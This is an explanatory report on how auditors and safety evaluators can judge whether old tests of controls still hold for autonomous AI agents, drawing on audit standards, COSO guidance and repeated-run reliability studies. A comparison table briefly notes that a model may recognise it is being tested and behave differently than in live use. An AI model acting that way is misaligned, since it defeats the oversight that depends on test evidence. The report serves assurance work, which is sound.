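# Assuring autonomous AI agents: when past test results still show that controls work

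## Controls, tests and AI agents

Assurance means gathering evidence about a system and judging whether that evidence gives people good reason to rely on the system. The assurer may be an internal or external auditor, a company's risk officer or a safety evaluator. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide by the British defence ministry's research laboratory, assurance provides confidence, which falls short of a guarantee, and requires a search for evidence against the system as well as for it. An assurer who finds no evidence against the system has probably not looked hard enough.

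An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out with software tools. COSO, a body sponsored by American accounting, finance and auditing associations, gives an example in its guidance *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). At month-end, an agent pulls a company's ledger data, runs the reconciliations, assigns follow-up tasks to staff and passes exceptions up for review. Auditors already examine processes that include this kind of work, and the people responsible for it want to know whether its safeguards work. Often their only evidence is a test run weeks or months earlier.

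Researchers have written little on how long such a test stays valid. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and similar systems by their main concern. The largest group, 105 papers, dealt mainly with behaviour on tasks, while only 14 dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid as a system and its surroundings change. A single reviewer chose the papers, and the counts measure volume rather than quality. Still, the group on lasting validity was the smallest or tied for smallest each time the team recounted the papers under other assumptions.

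### Controls and tests of controls

A control is a measure that an organisation takes to prevent a specified unwanted outcome, or to detect and correct it. For example, a rule that a manager must sign every purchase above $10,000 is a preventive control, and a monthly comparison of payments with signed orders is a detective control. Judging a control requires a stated target, which auditors of US-listed companies call the control objective. The term comes from *AS 2201*, the standard they follow when they examine controls over financial reporting, issued by their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). People who evaluate AI agents for safety don't have to follow this standard, but its terms are exact and suit that work well.

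Auditors distinguish failures of design from failures of operation. A control has a design deficiency if it would miss its objective even when everyone follows it. For example, if the $10,000 rule applies to each order separately, a buyer can split a $15,000 purchase into two orders that no manager sees. The rule has an operating deficiency if its design is sound but managers skip the signature, or if the person who signs lacks the authority or competence to do so. Operating effectiveness means that a control worked as designed in actual use, whether or not the design was adequate.

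An auditor often tests a control's design by following one transaction through the process from start to finish, questioning staff, watching them work and reading the documents they use. Tests of operation use the same methods and add re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again and compares the results. The PCAOB ranks questioning staff as ordinarily producing the least evidence, followed by observation, inspection of documents and re-performance. Questioning staff cannot by itself support a conclusion that a control works.

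A test of controls gathers evidence on a control's operating effectiveness. Each case where the control did not work as prescribed is a deviation. A control can still be effective despite a few deviations, because controls offer reasonable rather than absolute assurance. An absence of errors in the accounts does not prove that a control works, since a year without a fraudulent purchase may only mean that nobody attempted one. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor must test the control directly and may not infer its effectiveness from clean accounts.

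A test result applies to one system over one period. For the signature rule, the result might be that between 1 and 31 March, a manager with authority to sign approved each of the 40 purchases examined before the order went out. That result doesn't cover April, or a subsidiary with its own approval software. Auditors give their opinion on a company's controls as of a stated date, and their report must warn readers that projecting the result into future periods is risky, since conditions may change or compliance may deteriorate. To rely on a control when auditing the accounts, an auditor needs evidence that it worked throughout the period of reliance. Auditors may reuse old tests of automated controls under certain conditions, which ordinary software can often meet.

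### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents, starts from common features. Agents plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The framework then describes the parts that make up an agent.

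The central part of an agent is a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and generates text, including text that specifies the next action. Instructions in ordinary language set out the agent's role and limits. Tools let it act on other systems, for instance by querying a database or sending a payment. Permissions determine which tools it may use and what it may do with them. An agent that can read a supplier file but not change it poses a different risk from one that can do both. Memory holds information from earlier steps or tasks. Data sources, such as price lists or policy documents, supply the facts of the case. Other software connects these parts.

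In a typical run, the surrounding software gives the model its instructions, the request and whatever memory or data seems relevant. The model generates an action, such as a search for a supplier's past prices. If the permissions allow the action, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and gives everything back to the model. This repeats until the agent finishes or passes the matter to a person.

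Mirto and colleagues call the whole run a trajectory and write it as a sequence of triples, (s₀, a₀, m₀), (s₁, a₁, m₁) and so on to the last step. In each triple, s is the state of the agent and its environment at that step, a is the action taken, and m is a record of the circumstances, such as which tool the agent called, when, and on what evidence. A tester has to examine the whole trajectory because an agent can recommend the right supplier after skipping a credit check that policy requires, and a tester who compares only the final answer with the correct one will pass it.

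Configuration means everything that shapes an agent's behaviour at a given time: the model version, instructions, tools, permissions, memory, data sources and surrounding software. In its guidance, COSO recommends that organisations put prompts, thresholds and the connectors that fetch documents under the same change control as any other system setting. For high-impact uses, it also recommends keeping a "bill of materials" with the model version, parameters, prompts, outputs and plug-ins. If an agent has memory, that memory can grow with every task it completes, so its configuration can change without anyone editing it.

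### Degrees of autonomy

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions it is permitted to take, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide when and how to act. An agent with access to a company's bank account has a large action-space even if a person must confirm every transfer. An agent that sorts incoming mail without supervision has a small action-space but considerable autonomy.

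Autonomy depends partly on instructions, since a detailed procedure leaves fewer choices open than a request to use judgement. It depends more visibly on people. A semi-autonomous agent works with a person who approves each consequential step; an autonomous one completes its task without approval. The first version of the Singapore framework, from January 2026 (IMDA issued version 1.5 in May), has four levels along this range:

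- *Agent proposes, human operates.* A person directs and approves every step.
- *Agent and human collaborate.* The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time.
- *Agent operates, human approves.* The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount.
- *Agent operates, human observes.* The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

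Moving an agent along this scale also changes its controls, because human approval is a control. When a company lets an agent make payments below a preset amount without approval, it removes the control that used to cover them. A level's label can also overstate how much oversight people provide. People who review a capable system's output tend to trust it too readily, which is known as automation bias, and IMDA advises organisations to audit human oversight regularly for this reason. Mirto and colleagues add that escalation needs to be calibrated, because an agent that escalates too little hides cases that a person should see, and one that escalates too much wears out its reviewers.

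### When the agent performs a control, and when a control constrains the agent

The phrase "AI controls" covers two arrangements. In one, the agent performs a control, such as checking invoices against purchase orders and flagging mismatches. In the other, a control constrains the agent, such as a cap on its spending, a person who approves its exceptions, or a monitor that watches its actions and raises an alarm. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap*, a summary of the COSO guidance, points out that organisations may use AI within their own controls, so an assurer has to look out for both arrangements.

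The difference is clearest in what counts as failure. If an invoice-checking agent overlooks a duplicate invoice, the control has failed. If a purchasing agent tries to place an order above its spending cap and the cap blocks it, the agent has misbehaved but the control has worked.

When an agent performs a control, the assurer wants to know how well it catches what it should catch and how much anyone relies on it. COSO explains reliance with two examples about journal entries, the individual postings in a company's books. In the first, an AI system matches entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the postings based only on its output. The company is relying on the AI, so the AI's work must meet the full standard of evidence, with a record of the prompt, configuration and model version. In the second, the person responsible repeats the matching, on every item or a sample, and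 documents the review. The company is then not relying on the AI and needs less evidence about it. COSO also expects that organisations will increasingly judge AI systems against ranges of tolerable error on several measures, because a single pass-or-fail mark is poorly suited to a probabilistic system.

When a control constrains the agent, testers focus instead on the constraint. In another of COSO's examples, a reconciliation agent may post a match to the accounts by itself only when its confidence score exceeds a validated threshold and the item breaches no policy. Everything else goes to a queue for human review. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and fresh sampling must follow. The threshold is ordinary software, the queue depends on people, and the confidence score comes from the AI, so a test of the control has to cover all three.

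Some set-ups combine the two relations. For example, a company may use a second AI model to monitor its purchasing agent. The monitor constrains the purchasing agent and also performs a control, so someone has to test how reliably it detects what it should.

### Agents compared with conventional software

Most auditing practice for automated systems was developed for software that follows written rules. An opinion article in Gulf News takes as the typical case an approval workflow in a company's resource-planning system, whose permissions, transaction paths and rules could be defined and tested, and which stayed recognisably the same from one quarterly review to the next. The table compares this kind of software with an AI agent.

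| | Conventional software | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input and settings ordinarily give the same result | The same starting point can lead to different actions and results |
| Path | Programmers fix the steps and branches in advance | The model chooses steps as it goes, within its tools and permissions |
| How changes arrive | Mostly in releases that someone approves and dates | Also through provider updates, reworded instructions, new data and growing memory, sometimes without notice |
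| Unforeseen inputs | The program stops, reports an error or applies a rule meant for other cases | The agent works out a response that nobody programmed |
| Sensitivity to being tested | Test and live behaviour agree unless someone programs a difference | The model may be able to tell that it is probably in a test (evaluation awareness) |

Dstl places the boundary between autonomous and highly automated systems at the row on unforeseen inputs. Autonomous systems are valuable because they can respond to situations that nobody anticipated, but this ability also makes them hard to assure.

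The left-hand column is a simplification. Concurrent and distributed programs can also give different results from the same input, and Mirto and colleagues point out that testers have long dealt with them. They regard three features of agents as new or markedly worse: an open-ended range of actions that no one can list in advance, natural-language interfaces whose meaning can shift unnoticed, and memory that makes behaviour depend on history. An agent that runs through fixed stages in a fixed order is more like conventional software than one that chooses its tools afresh for each task. Every agent also contains a good deal of ordinary code. Testers can still use conventional methods to check a spending cap written into a payment system, whatever model the agent uses.

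### A purchasing agent in January and June

A hypothetical case will supply the worked numbers. Its outline follows the scenario in the Gulf News article; the figures are invented.

A company uses an agent to handle 5,000 purchasing requests a week. Most are routine, but some are exceptions, which depart from the company's purchasing policy, for instance by naming a supplier that is not on the approved list. In January the agent only recommends what to do, and the control is that a person approves each exception before the order goes out. An assurer samples 60 cases in which the control should have operated, checks each record and finds no deviation. The assurer concludes that the control operated effectively in January.

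By June, three things have changed. The provider has updated the model. The company has connected a supplier database, which gives the agent information it did not have in January. The agent may also now approve small exceptions itself, while larger ones still go to a person. On IMDA's scale, the agent has moved from roughly the first level, where the human operates, to the third, where the human approves only what exceeds a limit. The update and the database change the agent that the control constrains, while the new permission changes the control itself.

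The January finding is still true, whatever has happened since. In the 60 cases examined, a person approved the exceptions as the policy required. But in June the company's audit committee asks whether the control over purchasing exceptions works, and the assurer has no later test. Do the 60 clean cases from January still support an answer?

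## Why an old test can count for ordinary software, and where agents break the rule

Under American auditing rules, an auditor who tested an automated control last year may conclude that it still works this year without repeating the test, if the control has not changed and the company manages its software well. Auditors call this benchmarking, and the earlier test is the baseline. Benchmarking relies on an assumption about how software behaves that is safe for a program that matches invoices with purchase orders by a fixed rule, but much less safe for an AI agent that does the same job.

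### The benchmarking rule

In AS 2201, the PCAOB reserves benchmarking for "entirely automated application controls". An application control is a check inside the software that handles transactions, such as one that blocks payment of an invoice when no purchase order matches it. The PCAOB's reason is that these controls generally don't break down through human failure. Nobody has to remember to run them, and they work the same way at the end of a busy quarter as at the start.

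An auditor who wants to benchmark starts with the company's general controls, which protect all of its software by governing who may change a program, who may use it and how the computers run. These controls must be effective and must continue to be tested. Otherwise a programmer could alter the invoice check in spring and restore it in autumn without anyone noticing.

Next, the auditor verifies that the application control has not changed since the baseline. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how strictly the company controls changes to its programs. One useful record is a report of compilation dates, which shows when programmers last turned source code into the program that runs. If the invoice check was last compiled before the baseline, the code in use is probably the code that the auditor tested.

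An unchanged program can still give different results, because many controls read from files, tables and settings outside their own code. The PCAOB gives the example of a program that calculates interest income from a table of rates. If someone enters a wrong rate, the program will calculate correctly but report the wrong income. The auditor therefore has to consider the table as well as the program.

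A baseline also goes out of date. The PCAOB sets no fixed number of years and leaves the auditor to judge when to establish a new baseline. That judgement depends on the strength of the company's IT controls, any changes to the programs that contain the control, the timing of related tests and how much harm an error would do. It also depends on changes in the business. For example, a programmer may have designed a control on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. If, years later, the company starts posting credits, which are negative amounts, to the same account, the control stops being effective even though nobody has changed it.

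Benchmarking best suits a control that corresponds to one identifiable program, in an application that rarely changes and has reliable compilation dates. The PCAOB regards purchased software as especially suitable when the vendor gives customers no access to the source code, because the program is then unlikely to change. Amendments to AS 2201 that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave the benchmarking rule unchanged. They alter only a paragraph on planning the audit and add a new paragraph .99.

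### The international standard on earlier evidence

Auditors in many other countries follow International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 330 or a national version of it. The version issued by Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), is *ISA (UK) 330 (Revised June 2016)* (2016). It bases trust in old tests of software on the "inherent consistency of IT processing". Auditors may expect an automated control to keep working the same way until someone changes the program or the permanent data it uses. For the same reason, they may not need to test it on many transactions.

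Once an auditor has found that an automated control works, later tests can focus on whether program changes go through the proper approval, the company runs the authorised version and the other general controls are effective. If the company uses packaged software that it neither modifies nor maintains, the auditor may be able to show that there were no changes. The FRC accepts that evidence that a control was implemented, together with evidence that change controls work, may be substantial evidence that the control itself operates effectively.

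ISA 330's rules on reusing evidence from earlier audits cover both manual and automated controls. Before reusing an old result, the auditor must find out whether the control has changed significantly, by questioning staff and either observing the work or inspecting records. If a change affects the relevance of the old evidence, the auditor must test the control again in the current audit. Otherwise, the auditor must test it at least once in every third audit. The auditor must also test some controls every year, rather than testing all of them in the first year and none in the next two. For a control over a significant risk, meaning one that calls for special attention in the audit, the auditor can rely only on a test from the current period.

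If a company changes its system so that staff can obtain a new report from it, the old evidence probably remains relevant, but it loses its relevance if the change makes the system accumulate or calculate data differently. The FRC also lists circumstances that shorten the interval between tests or rule out reusing old evidence, including weak general IT controls, a significant manual element in the control, and staff changes that affect how people apply it. Even an unchanged control can be a risk if circumstances have changed and nobody has adapted it, as with the credits in the PCAOB's example.

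The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which writes the international original, is revising it. The board released drafts for consultation on 5 August (IAASB, 2026) and aims to finish the final text in the last quarter of 2027 (IAASB, *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027*, 2026). It proposes that the new rules apply at least 18 months after that, so the present ones should remain in force until 2029. According to *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper from Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, the draft confirms that evidence from an earlier period may be appropriate. The draft also includes explanatory material on how emerging technologies might affect the consistency of automated controls, and the board wants to know whether auditors support that material.

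A special rule for AI seems unlikely. The IAASB's *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) explains that the board prefers principles to rules for particular technologies. Auditors will have to judge for themselves whether a given system is consistent enough.

### The argument behind both rules

Both standards depend on the same reasoning, which can be set out as an argument:

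1. The control worked when the auditor tested it.
2. It behaves consistently: in the same configuration and under the same conditions, it treats like cases alike.
3. Nothing that affects its working has changed since the test.
4. Therefore it works now.

Auditors seldom need to discuss whether ordinary software is consistent, because they can take it for granted. A fixed rule that blocks one unmatched invoice will block every other invoice of the same description, so a test of one also shows how the rule handles those nobody tested. Code also doesn't wear out, so an old result still applies if nothing has changed. The auditor therefore only has to look for changes, which is what most of the conditions in both standards concern.

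The same evidence supports much less when a control doesn't behave consistently. Suppose a control blocks 98 of every 100 unmatched invoices, and chance determines which two get through. One successful test then shows very little. Confirming that nobody has changed the control since shows only that its unknown failure rate is probably unchanged. An auditor could still carry an old result forward as an estimate of that rate, but only if the original sample was large enough to estimate it.

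The FRC's phrase about consistency explains the benchmarking rule more exactly than the PCAOB's stated reason, freedom from human failure. When the PCAOB adopted AS 2201 in 2007, an automated control in a company's accounting system was ordinarily a piece of fixed code, so a control that ran without people was also consistent. An agent that approves orders on its own relies on a language model, which may handle similar cases differently. A company might argue that the agent still qualifies for benchmarking because no person takes part, which literally makes it an entirely automated control, and the PCAOB's reason seems to apply to it as well. An auditor who looks only for the absence of people will apply the rule to systems that it doesn't fit.

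### The purchasing agent, premise by premise

The 60 clean cases from January are evidence only about approval by people, because the agent approved no exceptions then. When a company uses substantially different controls at different times, the FRC expects the auditor to consider each separately. There is no baseline for the small exceptions that the agent now approves itself, so the argument fails at its first premise.

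The limit that separates small exceptions from large ones is itself a control, and whether it can be benchmarked depends on how the company built it. If the payment software compares each amount with the limit and holds back anything above it, the limit is an ordinary automated control. An assurer who tests it once could later benchmark it, whatever model the agent uses. If the company instead just instructed the agent to refer large exceptions to a person, the limit works only if the agent follows that instruction every time, so it is no more suitable for benchmarking than the agent's other decisions.

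Even if the purchasing agent had already approved small exceptions in January and had passed a test, its consistency would still be doubtful. On Monday it might ask a person to decide on a request for chairs from an unlisted supplier, and on Tuesday it might approve a nearly identical request itself. COSO's guidance starts from the principle that generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so people should treat its outputs as claims that need validation.

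A company can often reduce this variation by choosing settings that make a model's output more repeatable, but the benefit is limited because two purchasing requests are hardly ever identical. With fixed code, an assurer can read the rule, see that it compares only two supplier numbers, and conclude that the wording of a request makes no difference. Nobody can read a language model in this way, so the assurer has to test different requests to find out which differences affect its decision.

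The premise that nothing relevant has changed is plainly false in June, but the changes don't all have the same effect. If the new supplier database only adds an address to the screen of the person who approves large exceptions, the January evidence about that person's work probably remains relevant, like the old evidence in the FRC's example of the new report. If the agent uses the database to decide whether a request is an exception, the database affects which cases reach a person. The 60 old cases then provide little evidence about the requests that the agent now classes as routine.

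A customer who cannot alter purchased software can be fairly sure that it stays the same, which is why the PCAOB considers it suitable for benchmarking. A customer of a hosted model usually cannot alter the model either, but the provider can. COSO lists limited visibility of model updates as a risk of vendor AI. A company may therefore have excellent change controls over its own programs but no record of the most important change, the provider's update to the model.

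AS 2201 has a closer parallel in its rules on service organisations, outside firms whose services form part of a company's information system. An auditor often relies on a report about such a firm's controls. If a significant time has passed since the period the report covers, the PCAOB requires the auditor to ask management about later changes. Signs of change include new contract terms, differences in the data the firm sends, and errors in its processing. The auditor then decides whether to obtain more evidence. The need for it grows with the time elapsed, the importance of the service and the significance of the changes. An assurer can ask the same questions about a model provider, even if the provider does not formally count as a service organisation.

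The business around an agent can change even if nobody alters the agent or its model, as happened with the control that assumed positive amounts. COSO describes an accounting team that used generative AI to estimate uninvoiced expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model missed the change and failed to record the monthly expense. A month-end comparison of expected and actual figures revealed the omission, but the accounts took longer to close and the team had to make an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had a senior accountant review the model's logic at every close.

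A conventional program written on the assumption that invoices arrive monthly could have missed the expense too, but an auditor can find that assumption in the code or design documents before it causes an error. Nobody writes down the assumptions a model learns from past invoices, and they may become apparent only when the model makes an error.

### People are inconsistent too

An experienced auditor may object that none of this is new, because people are inconsistent too. They get tired, misread forms and leave for other jobs, yet auditors rely on controls that people perform, including the manager's signature on a large purchase. It is hard to see why inconsistency should disqualify an agent if it doesn't disqualify the manager.

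Auditors can rely on an inconsistent control, but they cannot benchmark it. The PCAOB has never extended benchmarking to controls that people perform. To test the manager's signature, an auditor ordinarily takes a new sample of purchases from the period of reliance and inspects the records. ISA 330 is more lenient and in principle lets an auditor leave a manual control untested for two audits, but a significant manual element or a change of staff can shorten that interval or rule out reusing the earlier result. The objection is therefore a good reason to rely on agents after a suitable test, but not to rely on an old test.

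It also suggests that an assurer could reasonably test an agent that performs a control in the same way as a member of staff who performs it. In June, the assurer would take two new samples of purchasing exceptions, one of those approved by people and one of those approved by the agent. A new model version would count as a change of staff. The January result would still be useful background on how people handled exceptions, but it could not replace the new samples.

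One limit of the comparison with staff is that an agent's errors tend to be correlated. Suppose 100 of the company's 5,000 weekly requests come from a newly acquired subsidiary, which uses a different form. If ten clerks share these requests equally and one misreads the form, ten requests go wrong, and a colleague may spot the mistake. If the agent misreads the form, all 100 may go wrong in the same way. Clerks can also share an error, for instance if they were all trained badly, but with a single model shared errors are normal. Testing a sample that includes none of the subsidiary's requests will not reveal this one.

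Such errors can do more damage when an agent makes them, because it can work through thousands of requests overnight. A person can approve only so many exceptions in a day, which limits the damage before someone notices. COSO observes that generative AI can scale errors and bias as well as quality, and recommends controls that keep small errors from becoming systemic.

Agents can also change much more suddenly than a workforce. Employees usually leave one at a time, while their colleagues keep working and train the newcomers. A model update is more like replacing the whole department overnight with people nobody has seen work. An assurer who had just finished sampling the old department's work would have to start again.

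Questioning also works less well with agents. An agent will answer questions about how it handles exceptions, but its answer is another output that needs checking against the records. The agent may describe the company's policy correctly and still make decisions that depart from it.

In other ways an agent is easier to test than a person. An assurer can submit the same thousand requests before and after an update and compare the decisions, but a manager would not tolerate such a test. If the provider allows it, a company can also keep its agent on one model version and lock its instructions and tools, whereas it cannot stop a manager from developing bad habits. If an agent's configuration is fixed, an old test of it might deserve more weight than an equally old test of a manager, though less than one of an ordinary invoice check. The assurer would still need to confirm that the work reaching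 the agent had not changed.

### COSO's advice on validation and retesting

COSO has published guidance on robotic process automation, in which software bots carry out predefined tasks by fixed rules. Its later guidance on generative AI, released on 23 February 2026, treats the technology as probabilistic and also as dynamic, because models, prompts and data can all change frequently. It recommends that organisations test an AI system's performance before and after deployment and retest it periodically to confirm that it remains reliable.

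COSO sets no general interval for retesting and links much of it to events instead. It says organisations should reassess the risks when a model, its prompts or its connections to data change significantly, and before the change affects operations. This includes changes by vendors, for which COSO suggests that a company may need independent verification or a contract that requires the vendor to notify it. COSO also advises validating vendor updates before deployment, which a company can do only if the vendor announces its updates or lets customers decide when to adopt them.

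Several of COSO's examples show what retesting might involve. In one, a company monitors expenses with a model and retrains it if its monthly precision (the share of its alerts that are correct) or recall (the share of real problems it catches) falls below a set level. The retrained model goes live only after people have compared it side by side with the old version and both the control's owner and the reviewers have approved it. In another example, a legal team uses AI to extract clauses from contracts. During quarterly monitoring, the team found that a vendor's update to the text-recognition software had made the results worse, and it reversed the update within 24 hours of finding the problem. But with quarterly monitoring, a bad update can go unnoticed for almost three months.

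For agents that carry out workflows, COSO recommends simulating changes to task routing before they go live and auditing the results afterwards. Before the purchasing company let the agent approve small exceptions, it could have run such a simulation by having the agent decide a set of past exceptions, without placing any orders, and comparing its decisions with those people had made. This would have given the company its first evidence about the new control and a rough baseline for June.

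Ongoing monitoring may miss a gradual loss of accuracy, so COSO also recommends separate evaluations. These include periodic audits of a model on historical and hypothetical data, sessions in which independent people challenge its results, and simulated attacks. Another method is to compare the outputs of several independent models. Their agreement is less reassuring the more their errors overlap. For example, two models that make the same mistake about the subsidiary's form will agree on a wrong answer.

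COSO doesn't discuss the benchmarking rule in AS 2201, so its guidance doesn't establish when an auditor may use an earlier test of an AI control in place of a new one. The guidance also isn't binding. KPMG stresses that it helps organisations apply COSO's 2013 framework and doesn't update the framework or establish required controls. KPMG also describes the testing approaches in the guidance as still evolving.

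In *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026), Deloitte nevertheless argues for moving from assurance at a single point in time to continuous monitoring, and warns that "set-and-forget" does not work. It suggests monitoring, among other figures, the percentage of AI outputs that people override. But if the purchasing staff override hardly any of the agent's recommendations in June, the recommendations may be good, or the staff may have stopped checking them, and only a new review of individual cases will show which.

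## How much a clean test record shows

Suppose that the agent, the people who approve its exceptions and the requests it receives are all the same as in January. The January result of 60 passes out of 60 then still applies, but it doesn't rule out a control that fails on one case in 25. Such a control would produce the same record about one time in twelve.

### The bound after a run of passes

Let p be the control's failure rate, the probability that it fails on a randomly drawn case. The control passes one case with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't make failure on the others more likely, it passes n cases in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

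With a failure rate of 10%, a sample of 60 would come out clean only about once in 560 tries. With a failure rate of 1%, it would come out clean 55% of the time. A clean sample of 60 therefore counts heavily against the higher rate and hardly at all against the lower one. To draw a line between them, statisticians conventionally look for the failure rate at which a clean sample would turn up just 5% of the time:

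(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. It is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean cases | 95% upper bound | Shortcut 3/n | Possible deviations in 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% | 565 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 244 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 50 |

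If a control has to work on all 5,000 of the purchasing agent's weekly requests, 60 clean cases are consistent with up to about 244 deviations a week. The January control covered only exceptions, so if those made up a tenth of all requests, the same record would be consistent with up to about 24 missed approvals a week.

The bound is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true number of deviations may be zero. The 95% describes the method, in that an assurer who uses it on many controls will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 4.9%, which would depend on how likely different rates were before the test.

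Whether 4.9% is low enough depends on how much harm a deviation would do. An audit committee might accept it for purchases of office chairs. It is also the best bound that 60 cases can give, since none of them failed. If one had failed, the bound would have been 7.7%.

### Why one pass can be enough for a fixed rule

With n = 1, the bound is 95%, so a single pass by itself shows almost nothing, even about ordinary software. An auditor can still test an invoice check just once, because a fixed rule treats similar invoices the same way. Most of the auditor's confidence comes from knowing the code, and the test only confirms that the program runs as written.

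Nobody has this kind of knowledge of a very large program. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA analysis, Butler and Finelli note that software is either correct or incorrect, but its inputs arrive unpredictably, so its failures do too. Testers of complex software therefore use the same binomial formula they would use for a random process.

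An AI agent adds a second source of chance because its output varies from run to run. Mirto and colleagues conclude that testers have to establish how much variation is acceptable and cannot simply require every run to repeat the last. For example, it may not matter whether the purchasing agent looks up the price or the supplier first, but it does matter whether the agent refers an exception to a person.

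Even a small chance of error adds up over repeated runs. Suppose an agent has a 98% chance of handling a request correctly, and an assurer submits the request ten times. If the runs are independent, the agent has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of getting all ten right. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a framework for testing agents under stress, uses the same formula but warns that runs are often not independent.

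The 82% also assumes that every request is equally hard. An agent that always gets 49 out of 50 requests right and always gets the fiftieth wrong would have the same 98% average, but it would succeed on all ten runs for 98% of requests. Its errors would be much easier to deal with, because the company could find the kind of request that causes them and send those requests to a person. Running each request once can't distinguish this agent from one that has a 2% chance of failing on every request.

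### Measurements of agents over repeated runs

Researchers have recently begun to run agents many times on the same tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran each of 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking, processing a refund or granting an employee access to an application. Each agent talked to a simulated user and worked with simulated company databases, which the team reset before every run. A run counted as a success only if the databases ended up with every required change and no others. The table gives the results for four of the models; the last column is 507 minus the sum of the two columns before it.

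| Model | Success on a single run | Tasks passed on all 20 runs | Tasks failed on all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 | 408 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass rate on a single run, but Claude Opus 5 passed every run on nearly twice as many tasks. If all tasks had been equally hard for Claude Opus 5 and its runs independent, it would have passed all 20 runs on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on 47.5%, because it passed many tasks consistently and consistently failed others. Kimi-K3 passed some runs and failed others on four out of five tasks, so a single pass on one of those tasks was little evidence that it would pass the next run.

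Some of this variation comes from the test, because the simulated user did not always reply the same way and the team counted technical faults, such as errors connecting to a model, as failures. The tasks are also hard, so a company's agent may well do better on routine purchases. But the gap between single-run and repeated success is too large for an assurer to ignore.

In the same experiment, a tester who read only the agent's closing message and its list of actions would have passed many of the failed runs. Across 12 of the models, 81% of the failed runs ended normally after the agent had made at least one change to the records, and 67% did so with no error message from the last tool the agent used. The 95% bound assumes that the tester recognises every deviation. If the tester misses half of them, 60 clean cases rule out only failure rates above about 9.7%.

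Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. 165 tasks came from GAIA, which tests web browsing, working with files and multi-step reasoning, and 26 came from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. To remove as much randomness as they could, they set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word.

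Each task's consistency score was (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. A task scores 1 if all five runs have the same outcome, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Average scores were low for all 15 models, even though an agent that always fails also scores 1. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, because rounding in parallel computations and the load on a provider's servers can still alter the output. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

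*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the intraclass correlation to separate an agent's inconsistency from differences between tasks. This is the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. A value of 1 means that repeated runs of a task always agree. On the GAIA benchmark, the values ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 across models, so about 70% of the variation in the least consistent model's results came from differences between runs of the same task.

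An agent's consistency can also depend on the decision it has to make. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on tasks where it should have stopped and steadier on tasks where it should have gone ahead. Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern. On one group of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents never got every decision right on all three attempts. An assurer should therefore repeat both the requests that the purchasing agent should refer to a person and those it should approve, because an agent that reliably approves but only sometimes refers could still have a good average.

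### Similar cases count for less

The 4.9% bound requires 60 independent cases. Suppose instead that the sample consists of ten requests on each of six forms. An agent that gets one request on a form wrong is more likely to get others on that form wrong, so testing a tenth request on the same form adds much less information than testing the first request on a new one.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between cases within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing the 60 cases by 5.5 gives an effective sample of about 11, which raises the upper bound from 4.9% to about 24%. If the cases in a group always passed or failed together, the 60 cases would count as only six, and the bound would be 39%.

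These figures are approximate because the correlation alone doesn't determine how often a whole group has no failures. Under the beta-binomial distribution, a common model for grouped results, the bound for the same example is about 16%, still more than three times the figure for independent cases. The correlation of 0.5 is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues found on GAIA, but they measured repeated runs of one task, which may agree more than runs of different but similar tasks.

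Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each of 507 tasks, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. If these runs had been independent, Claude Opus 5's success rate would have had a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. The team treated all 20 runs of a task as one group and reported a 95% interval from 62.8% to 70.2%, a margin of about 3.7 points. The 10,140 runs therefore gave about as much precision as 610 independent ones.

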